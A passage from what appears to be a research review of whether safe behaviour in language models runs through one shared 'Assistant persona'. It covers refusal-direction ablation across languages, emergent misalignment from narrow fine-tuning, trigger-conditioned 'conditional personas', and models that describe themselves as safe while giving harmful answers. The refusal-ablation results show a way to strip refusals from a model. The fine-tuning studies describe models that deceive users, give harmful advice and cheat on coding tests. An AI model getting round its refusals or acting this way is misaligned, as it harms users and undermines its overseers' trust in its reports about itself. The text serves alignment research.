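A year earlier, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the OpenAI team led by another Wang) had reported much cleaner transfer for a single behavior. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages and took the differences in mean activations between the two kinds of request as candidate directions. For each source language, they chose the candidate whose removal reduced refusals most while changing the model's other predictions little.

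Removing the English refusal direction made every model tested comply far more with harmful requests in every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance, which approached or exceeded 90% in nearly all the other languages. Adding the directions brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The refusal directions were approximately parallel across languages.

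Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, the three main models already complied with 57% to 83% of harmful Yoruba requests. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered its compliance rate in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tests whether Yoruba is a special case by repeating the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

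| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The raw figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are hard to read because the model was already complying with most of them. Ivanova therefore computed the share of the remaining room that each intervention used up:

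$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}.$$

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir by only 9.8 points, but that is 81% of the room available for an increase ($\Delta = 0.81$). Removing the Belarusian direction gives $\Delta = 0.13$ in Bashkir, and removing Bashkir's own direction gives $\Delta = -1.30$, because the model complied less than before. $\Delta$ divides the change in compliance by the room available, so it exaggerates small changes when that room is small. The −1.30 corresponds to a fall of about 16 points.

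Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik, the two languages where the model rarely refuses, do not reliably change refusal in any language. The results support this better for Bashkir than for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, which is 63% of the possible increase, and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. The study reports no random-direction control, so it is hard to know whether this is partial transfer or general disturbance, but either way transfer in this model is a matter of degree.

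Transfer is also only loosely related to how well the directions align. At the layer where Ivanova extracted them, the Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly perpendicular to the English direction, but removing the Tajik direction still had the effects just described. The Bashkir direction aligned best with English about five to ten layers later, and the Tajik direction several layers earlier.

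A third study found almost no geometric transfer. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English refusal direction $r_{\text{en}}$ reappears in the difference $r_\ell$ between harmful and harmless requests in another language:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell) \cdot \frac{\lVert r_\ell \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}.$$

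The figure was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language, and sometimes negative. Swahili in a Llama model was the exception at 27%, but in a Mistral model it was −7%. As the right-hand side shows, a low figure can mean that the difference points in another direction or is just short. Oppong and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their results are evidence about whether the direction is present, but not about whether intervening on it would work.

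Experiments on other models suggest that languages share part of the mechanism behind safe behavior. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) disabled safety-related neurons that other languages share with English. Harmful answers in those languages became 5.7 to 11.9 points more common, compared with at most 1.4 points when random neurons were disabled.

### Why transfer can succeed without a shared persona

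The refusal experiments all concern one behavior, so transfer across languages doesn't show that refusal shares a representation with other safe behaviors. If a model had separate mechanisms for refusal and honesty, and each worked in every language, a refusal direction from English would still transfer perfectly to German and Thai. A general harm detector would also transfer, and Wang, Wang and colleagues' method of comparing harmful with harmless requests is well suited to finding one. They note that a model has to identify harm before it refuses, so their refusal direction may lie downstream of that recognition.

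Many other properties transfer across languages. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, extracted directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages and used them to steer the model in a language other than the one they came from. Averaged over 408 comparisons, steering raised the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. A persona is an implausible explanation for this result. In multilingual models, transfer may be normal for any reasonably abstract property.

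One reason could be that the models convert other languages into something close to English internally. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that English steering vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. If a Thai request reaches the middle layers in a nearly English form, any mechanism trained only on English would handle it too. The common form need not be English, though. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found very similar internal features across languages in models trained on several mixtures of languages, some of which included no English.

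The prompts can also make the directions from different languages look similar. If every language's test set is translated from the same English list, the harmful requests cover the same subjects in every language, and so do the harmless ones. Part of the difference between the harmful and harmless means then reflects subject matter, and that part will be similar in all languages. Oppong and colleagues tried to address this by having native speakers rewrite the translated requests for their own cultures. The literal and rewritten versions gave directions with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, but both calculations subtract the same harmless average, which by itself raises the similarity.

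The evidence on persona-like traits is encouraging but limited. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that weight changes learned from English dialogues shifted the personality of Korean and Chinese models in the intended direction. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning a small multilingual model family on insecure English text spread misalignment to all eight languages tested. It spread more to languages whose internal representations overlapped more with a shared misalignment direction. The persona account predicts this pattern, but a shared signal for harm would also produce it.

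### Why transfer can fail despite a shared persona

A model might represent the same character in Swahili as in English but along a different direction, and read it out along that direction too. In the toy model, let the English state and all three English readouts be $p$, and let the Swahili state and readouts be $q$, where $q^\top p = k$. Ablating the English direction while the model answers in Swahili leaves each score at

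$$s_i = q^\top\big(q - p\,p^\top q\big) = 1 - k^2.$$

With the measured Swahili similarity of $k = 0.378$, ablation lowers each score only from 1 to 0.86. Steering along $p$ changes the scores by $k$ times the size of the push, so it would show more transfer than ablation. An experimenter who tried only ablation could conclude that the Assistant persona has little to do with safe behavior in Swahili, even though the persona produces all of it. Whether this counts as one persona is partly a matter of definition, but in practice it would mean that a good score in English is weak evidence about Swahili.

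The direction may also sit at a different depth, as Ivanova's Bashkir result suggests, so a test at one layer can miss it.

Poor extraction can produce the same failure. Wang, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, so that the activations would relate to refusal. In a language where the model complies with about 90% of harmful requests, this presumably leaves few clear examples, so the Bashkir direction may be bad because it was extracted from a poor sample.

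Finally, the model may not know the language well. Oppong and colleagues' native speakers saw models copy the prompt, switch into other languages and produce broken Amharic script. Such output distorts the behavioral scores in both directions. It lowers the measured probability of a standard refusal phrase, but it can also be mistaken for safe behavior because, as *AfriGuard* (2026) points out for African languages, bad text may look like a decision not to help. Weak ability does not explain every failure, though. A Mistral model complied with one harmful Swahili request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so it evidently understood the request.

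### A design that separates these cases

Measuring several behaviors in each language does most of the work. Say an experimenter extracts a direction from English refusals, ablates it, and scores refusal and honesty in English and Swahili. The possible structures predict different results:

| Behavior tested | One persona for all languages | A separate persona in each language | Separate mechanisms, each working in all languages |
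|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in Swahili | falls | mostly intact | falls |
| Honesty in English | falls | falls | intact |
| Honesty in Swahili | falls | mostly intact | intact |

The published refusal studies fill in only the first row, which doesn't distinguish the first column from the last. Yoo and colleagues' steering test also scored only whether the model helped with harmful requests. The design still can't distinguish a persona from a harm signal that also supports honesty.

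Each language also needs its own estimate of extraction noise. Yoo and colleagues' repeat runs in English and Swahili are a good model, but they would be better with independently written prompts for each run, so that translation errors did not count as agreement. It would also help to split each axis the way Liu and colleagues split theirs, into the part along the average of the other languages' directions and the remainder. In their tests on figures of speech, the average steered at least as well as a language's own direction, and the remainder steered worse. If the same held for the Assistant Axis and several safe behaviors, the differences between languages would matter much less than the cosine similarities suggest.

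Ablation is more informative in languages where the model usually refuses harmful requests, and steering towards refusal is more informative where it usually complies. In Tajik, Ivanova's model already complied with 92% of harmful requests, so ablation could raise compliance by at most 8 points, while adding the English direction lowered it to 43%. In English, the model already refuses almost all harmful requests, so steering can barely increase refusals. An experimenter who steers towards refusal in a language the model handles poorly also has to check that the model can still answer harmless questions in that language.

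## Transfer across formats and tasks

The transfer test also applies across formats and tasks within one language. If a model's safe behavior runs through one persona representation, a direction found in ordinary chat should have the same effects when a request comes as a code template or a document to summarize. Similarly, if fine-tuning changes which character a model plays, then fine-tuning several copies of one model on different bad examples should shift the same representation in each copy.

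To test transfer across formats, an experimenter extracts a direction in one format, then steers or ablates it in another while scoring several behaviors. To test transfer across separately trained copies of a model, the experimenter extracts the direction from one copy and intervenes on another. The copies must come from the same original model, because separately pre-trained models have unrelated residual-stream coordinates, which makes cosine similarity between their directions meaningless. Most of the evidence concerns misbehavior, because researchers studying emergent misalignment have many copies of one model with different bad training.

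### Similar directions in different fine-tunes

Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models that had become misaligned after training on different datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, but disputes what the result means. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues could also suppress misbehavior in one model with a direction from another, as expected if the misbehavior ran through a common route in both models.

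Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue for a common route from behavioral evidence in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers written in an evil, sycophantic or fact-inventing character. The training questions came from a single field, such as health or car maintenance, but the trait also appeared in the other fields. The evil character hardly changed scores on a broad knowledge test, so lost ability doesn't explain the shift.

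But people ask for advice in all these fields, so the experiment varied the topic and kept the format nearly constant. The training answers also displayed the trait directly, which makes its appearance elsewhere less surprising than a model suggesting bank robbery after training on bad car advice. Su and colleagues don't claim that character is the only factor in misalignment.

### Three attention heads in common

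Models can have similar directions even if different parts of the network produce them, so Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction $\hat v$ from 50 prompts, each paired with one misaligned and one aligned response. Then they ran the original model and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output in the fine-tuned copy. A head's score is how far this moved the state at layer 23 towards the direction:

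$$R(H) = \cos(h_{\text{patched}}, \hat v) - \cos(h_{\text{original}}, \hat v).$$

Three of the 368 heads before that layer were among the top five in every copy. If each top five were drawn at random, the expected number of heads shared by all of them would be about 0.0009. All the selected heads lie in layers 17 to 22, near the point of measurement, but random draws from just the 96 heads in those layers would still give an expected overlap of only about 0.014.

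The heads also affect behavior. Haseeb and Tahir let each copy write freely while replacing the outputs of its own top five heads with the original model's. The table shows the percentage of responses that were misaligned but coherent, out of 144 per condition.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
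| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The random heads came from the same layers, in the same numbers, and the responses did not become less coherent. This result covers all five heads of each copy, including those the copies don't share.

A second experiment used only the three shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one copy into another and measured $S$, the target's preference for a fixed misaligned response over an aligned one. They report the share of the heads' original effect that the donor restored:

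$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{original model}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{original model}}}.$$

For example, the finance copy had an average preference of 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with heads from the original model, and −0.037 with heads from the medical copy. The medical heads restored about 0.07 of the 0.12 lost with the original model's heads. Averaged prompt by prompt, the ratio of restored to lost preference was 0.59 for this pair and between 0.83 and 1.19 for the other five pairs. A ratio above 1 means that the other copy's heads had a larger effect than the receiving copy's own heads.

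This is good evidence that the three copies use some of the same machinery, but it comes from one small base model, one training run per dataset and nine test prompts. The direction-finding step may also have favored agreement among the copies, because all three processed the same 50 pairs of responses, written by the medical copy, and slightly different versions of one model will represent the same texts in similar ways. A useful extra control would transplant the heads from a copy fine-tuned on good medical advice. If these heads also raised the preference for misaligned responses, the effect would reflect something about advice in general. Haseeb and Tahir had such a copy but used it only to check that replacing its heads did no harm.

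### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues think that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest on inputs similar to the training data. They tested this with information from before the fine-tuning. They averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts to get a center $\mu$, then computed the distance of each test prompt, with activation $x$, from that center:

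$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(x, \mu).$$

The 822 test prompts were ordinary user requests that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored each answer for evil from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and its answer's score was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more evil answers. In the models without the bad fine-tuning, the average was only −0.07.

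Single answers are less predictable than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues computed it on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, and at the layer where the correlation was strongest. Their judge's scores also correlated only at about 0.6 with human ratings. Still, the relationship was negative at many layers and in every combination.

Li, Dai and colleagues also tested whether a general evil persona would produce the same pattern. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was −0.08, though it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. When they used example dialogues instead, the average was +0.43. The fine-tuned models averaged −0.75 on the same prompts. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching the whole model to an evil persona.

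That conclusion is sound for a persona that is active everywhere. But fine-tuning might teach the model to play a bad character only in certain contexts, and that character would also fade with distance. The distance results show where misbehavior appears but not whether it has one cause or several. An experimenter could investigate this by scoring several kinds of misbehavior at each distance. If harmful advice and lying about facts have a common cause, they should fade at the same rate, but if they have separate causes, their rates could differ.

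### The same content in another format

Insecure code produces less broad misalignment than bad advice, and Li, Dai and colleagues suspected that the format was part of the reason. They rewrote datasets in a different format, keeping the content the same. In one example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant wrongly says that the routine rules out donating for at least six months. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a program that decides eligibility, and the assistant's code contains the same mistake. They also rewrote the insecure code data as requests for advice. Changing the format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

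The directions depended on format too. In one Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The comparison in a Qwen model is more telling, because it separates content from format:

| Direction from bad medical advice compared with direction from | Cosine similarity |
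|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes in art and music, in chat format | 0.80 |
| The same medical advice, as code | 0.46 |
| Unpopular tastes in art and music, as code | −0.12 |

The directions for a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos and for bad medical advice were closer to each other than the directions from two versions of the same medical advice, even though the two topics have little in common.

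Two directions with low similarity can still have similar effects, so Li, Dai and colleagues tested the directions by ablating them in the Olmo model they had fine-tuned on medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If the two directions had been interchangeable, both ablations would have reduced the rate. Li, Dai and colleagues report no random-direction control for this test, so some of the increase could come from general disturbance. However, ablating a shared misalignment direction would be unlikely to triple the rate of coherent misbehavior.

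Nadaf found overlapping subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code, which suggests that a shared representation of bad character might still exist before fine-tuning. If so, the fine-tuned models would differ in how much they use that representation and in what else they learn.

### How similar datasets produce a false convergence

The medical, financial and sports advice datasets share a format and probably a tone, so they are not three independent tests of a common cause. The bad answers are brisk and confident and tend to leave out warnings, whatever the subject. A model fine-tuned on any of these datasets may learn this tone, and the difference in mean activations between its misaligned and aligned answers will then include it.

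Let the direction from dataset $k$ be the sum of a tone component $f$, which is the same for all three datasets, and a component $m_k$ specific to that dataset's misbehavior:

$$v_k = f + m_k, \qquad \cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{\lVert f \rVert^2}{\lVert f \rVert^2 + \lVert m \rVert^2}.$$

The formula assumes that the components are perpendicular and that all the $m_k$ have the same length. If the tone component is twice as long as the others, the similarity is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. Soligo and colleagues found about the same similarity, although in this example the models' misbehavior has nothing in common.

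Interventions across models could also mislead. Suppose the judge's misalignment score for model 2 is the projection of the model's state onto $v_2$, because the judge rates brisk answers without warnings as more harmful. If the state is $v_2$ itself, ablating $v_1$ removes a fraction $\cos^2(v_1, v_2) = 0.64$ of the score. An experimenter would see one model's direction suppress most of another model's misalignment and conclude that the two share a mechanism for harm. Tone could also explain the shared heads if they help produce it.

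A dataset in another format breaks the pattern because its direction doesn't contain $f$. So how much the datasets differ in everything except misbehavior matters more than how many there are.

### Transfer across topics and across tasks

Most tests of emergent misalignment vary the topic but keep the task the same. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied both. They fine-tuned a separate model on misaligned examples from each of the 12 combinations of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing), then tested every model on all 12.

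Misalignment spread to other topics more readily than to other tasks. A model fine-tuned on bad medical tutoring also tutored badly in finance, but it did less harm when asked for a summary. Misalignment did transfer strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because the model tells the user what to do in both tasks.

Some tasks, such as summarizing a passage about mathematics, leave a malicious character little room to do harm, so a low misalignment rate on them is weak evidence that the character is absent. Askin and colleagues confirmed that prompts with more room for a harmful answer had higher misalignment rates. But room for harm can't be the whole explanation, because a test task leaves the same room whichever task the model was trained on, and misalignment was usually highest when the two tasks matched.

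The persona account predicts the spread across topics, but the same pattern appeared in an experiment without characters. Askin and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language. Its tasks were rules for picking steps out of a sequence, and each task had two acceptable answers, such as the last step and the first. They trained the model to give the first kind of answer, then fine-tuned it to give the second kind for one combination of topic and task. The change spread to other topics when the task stayed the same, and much less when the task changed. It also spread more widely for tasks the model had already learned well. Switching between two arbitrary answers has no moral content, so a change that spreads across topics is weak evidence for a persona.

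Another experiment compared what two misaligned models passed on through distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. Askin and colleagues distilled teachers with different bad training into well-behaved students. They used prompts unrelated to that training and filtered the responses to remove harmful content. The percentages below are the students' misalignment rates.

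| Teacher's bad training | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

When the researchers swapped the responses, so that each student learned from one teacher's probabilities on text written by the other, the students' misbehavior still matched the teacher that supplied the probabilities. The teachers therefore passed on a pattern of where to misbehave. A single score for how bad the student's character is could explain both rows only if it strongly affected medical tutoring and barely affected sports summaries.

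Reversing misalignment was less selective. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples from almost any topic and task brought its misalignment close to zero. Perhaps all good examples restore the same Assistant persona. Askin and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for a similar asymmetry in distillation, which is that extensive safety training before the bad fine-tuning gave the models a well-established state to return to. That state could be one persona or several separate habits.

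### Misbehavior behind a trigger

A test can miss a bad persona if it leaves out whatever activates it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea or fishing, the rate of misaligned answers rose to between 1.4% and 8.7% on the three questions they highlight.

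The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful dialogues gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when up to 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when instructed to format their answers as a Python string, the models gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the 20% insecure code mixture and 25.0% with the 90% mixture, although the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

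When the trigger was present, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users, although none of these behaviors was in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call these "conditional personas", characters that the model plays only in certain contexts. Su and colleagues created such a persona deliberately. They fine-tuned models on 500 examples that paired a trigger phrase with a bad character and 500 that had good answers and no trigger phrase. The character's traits then appeared strongly with the phrase and stayed near normal levels without it.

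Misbehavior that fails to transfer across formats may depend on a mechanism specific to one format, or the format may control whether a general persona is active. Activating a general persona should change many behaviors together, whereas a format-specific mechanism should change only the behaviors learned in that format.

The breadth of the triggered misbehavior favors the persona explanation, but the results for individual questions complicate it. The average rate under the trigger rose with the share of insecure code, while for some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check that this was not noise. If a single strength $p$ of a bad persona determined every answer, the misalignment rate on question $i$ would be

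$$s_i = g_i(p), \qquad g_i \text{ increasing},$$

and a model with a larger $p$ would do at least as badly on every question. The observed pattern breaks this rule, so one bad persona of varying strength doesn't account for it. Several bad characters, or one character plus some habits specific to certain questions, might.

Africa and Irving (2026), in *Thousand-dimensional structure*, a post from the organization Resolution, also reject the idea of a single dimension running from good to evil. They review results in which training one behavior shifted others, and hope that a structure of perhaps a thousand dimensions describes which behaviors change together. On that view, researchers should expect partial transfer between formats. They also warn that if some of a model's goals lie outside its persona, an intervention on the persona could fail to prevent bad behavior.

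Training can also select a mechanism that works only on the trained tasks. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model built with 20 competing policies, each of which answered only some types of question. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on three types selected the one policy that covered all three. Accuracy on the three remaining types fell to 0, although those questions required the same abilities. Because the experimenters planted the policies, the result shows that such a collapse is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

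### Trait directions that change with the character

Most researchers extract trait vectors from the default Assistant, but a change of format or task may also change which character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness differed depending on which character the model played during extraction. The differences were consistent across traits and characters, and they affected how well the vectors worked for steering and detection.

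As with languages, a failed transfer is therefore hard to interpret. If an honesty direction found in ordinary chat has no effect on a coding task, honesty in code may have its own mechanism, or the model may represent honesty along another direction because the task has drawn it into a somewhat different character.

An experimenter can check for this by measuring the model's position among its characters in both formats, for example along the Assistant Axis. If the position is the same and the honesty direction still fails, a separate mechanism becomes more likely. If the position differs, the experimenter should re-extract the honesty direction from examples in the second format and repeat the test with the new direction.

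### The spread of good traits

Good behavior can spread as bad behavior does. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI partly on conversations in which it was rewarded for 15 traits, including honesty, openness to redirection and caution about risk. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was standard. They trained a comparison model on standard data alone, with the same amount of computation.

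The model with the extra 5% did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 tests and declined significantly on 3, in the statistical sense. In a narrower version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and that model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on coding tasks that have no honest solution rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

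Jagadeesh and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the trained model's higher scores. When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of the 10 tests they checked, so the conversations alone were not responsible. The trained model refused more often on the safety tests, in 23.9% of responses compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when they compared only questions that both models answered.

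The trained model was also less affected by an instruction to play a careless medical adviser. The instruction lowered its average score on health tests from 0.455 to about 0.336, and the comparison model's from 0.395 to 0.144. An instruction to play a careful adviser helped both models about equally. A model with a firmer good character might well behave this way.

All of this evidence is behavioral, and several mechanisms could produce it. The training rewarded many traits at once, so it could have strengthened a separate habit for each. Any habit that works on all topics will carry over from health to coding. Many of the scores would also rise if the model got better at detecting possible harm.

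The trained model scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on realistic software tasks, which suggests another explanation for the transfer. Training that rewards caution and checking may simply have made the model more careful, and careful work improves answers in health, code and science whether or not the model has a conscientious character.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared scores across OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and found that the average correlation between alignment tests was only 0.107. The leading component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with at most about 20.8% expected by chance. There may be some common factor, but most of the differences between models were specific to particular tests.

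A more revealing version of the experiment would reward one trait and measure the others. If training only honesty also made a model more willing to accept correction, separate habits would be a less plausible explanation, provided the honesty examples contained nothing resembling acceptance of correction. The researchers could then look for the direction that changed most during training and remove it from the trained model. If the two traits depend on a shared persona, both gains should disappear together.

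## Links between safe behavior and self-description

A character has a view of itself as well as a way of acting, so if one persona produces a model's safe behavior, it should also shape the model's answers to questions such as whether it is honest or would put a user at risk. The model's self-description should then change when its behavior changes, and an intervention on either should affect the other. If each safe behavior has its own mechanism, self-description probably has a separate one too, and there is no particular reason to expect it to change with the other behaviors.

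Researchers test the link between a model's safe behavior and its self-description in three ways. The simplest is to compare many models and check whether those that describe themselves as careful also act carefully. The second is to alter one model, usually by fine-tuning, and check whether its behavior and self-description change together. The most demanding is to train a model only on statements it makes about itself and check whether its behavior changes.

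### Personality questionnaires

Across models, self-descriptions have predicted behavior poorly. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models two questionnaires written for people, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-control. The models then did tasks on which people's scores correlate with those traits. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and scored higher if it switched sides. In the risk-taking task, it decided how many cards to turn over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task score were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in human studies, compared with 50% expected by chance.

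Telling a model to play a character changed its questionnaire answers much more than its behavior. Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, then tested whether the models' scores could predict which runs had included the instruction. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor, with standardized coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 across three wordings of the instruction. Sycophancy, which goes with agreeableness in people, was a weak one, with coefficients of −0.05 to 0.32.

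Questionnaires written for people may suit chat models badly, since items such as "I sweat when anxious" don't apply to software. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, removed such items and rewrote the others as statements about the advice a model gives. They built realistic dilemmas from each statement so that the self-report and the behavior concerned the same thing. To avoid dilemmas with an obvious right answer, they compared the two only where fewer than 70% of human raters agreed.

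All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the dilemmas. This contrast alone is weak evidence of a mismatch, because a rating on a seven-point scale can't be compared directly with a share of dilemmas. But models that rated themselves as more impulsive than others also often did not give more impulsive advice.

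Neither study measured refusal of harmful requests or acceptance of correction. Han and colleagues also looked for links within each model, across repeated runs. Post-training typically makes questionnaire answers more uniform (they found about 40% less variation on the personality dimensions), which left little variation that could predict behavior. Still, these models' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to how they behaved.

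### Self-reports that follow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning produces much larger changes, and models' self-reports often change to match. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes a similar earlier result from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that followed an unstated policy, such as writing insecure code or taking risky decisions. The models could later describe the policy, although no training example had done so.

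Vaugrante and colleagues asked whether this extends to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and then on correct versions of the same material. At each stage they gave the model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, sampled ten answers to each, and scored the worst. They also had the model place itself between pairs of labels such as "harmless" and "harmful". The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models scored near 0 on both measures.

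| Training material | Measure | After the bad examples | After the good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Self-assessment as harmful | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmfulness | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Self-assessment as harmful | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Both measures rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across all 15 model versions. Those versions are three models at several stages of training, so the correlation adds little to the observation that the measures changed together.

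Harmful behavior and self-description are less closely linked than the correlation suggests. If the strength of one bad persona determined both scores, a more harmful model would also describe itself as more harmful. The trivia models after the good examples were slightly more harmful than the code models after the bad ones (0.43 against 0.39), but they described themselves as far less so (0.14 against 0.36). The scoring may explain part of this difference. The code models often produced irrelevant text, and Vaugrante and colleagues gave ambiguous answers a neutral 0.5 on two of the four self-assessment formats, which would raise a confused model's score. The second round of fine-tuning may also have restored the models' self-descriptions faster than their behavior.

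OpenAI researchers saw self-description change along with behavior in o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. They trained it with rewards for incorrect information or insecure code. The original model's reasoning sometimes mentioned its role as ChatGPT. After the training, the reasoning occasionally named a different role, such as a "bad boy persona". Nobody had asked the model to describe itself, so a rehearsed answer is an unlikely explanation. But the model named such a role only occasionally, so doing so can't have been necessary for the misbehavior. It may only have justified a bad answer the model would have given anyway.

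### When a harmful model calls itself safe

The link between safe behavior and self-description did not hold in a study of six kinds of bad training. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme sports advice, insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice. They showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more in its values and typical behavior.

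The finance, medical and sports models, which the researchers call "coherent-persona" models, picked the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. On 87% to 93% of the test questions, they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The code, security and legal models, called "inverted-persona" models, picked the aligned system every time, although they gave at least one harmful answer on 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. A replication on Llama 3.1 70B produced the same split, with somewhat lower rates.

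Taking the worst of ten answers makes a model look more harmful than it usually is. If each answer has a probability $q$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{10},$$

which is 0.65 for $q = 0.1$. A model that is harmful one time in ten could therefore match the insecure-code figure and still be right to say that its typical behavior is aligned. This excuse doesn't work as well for the security and legal models. Their harmful shares were about as high as those of the models that called themselves misaligned.

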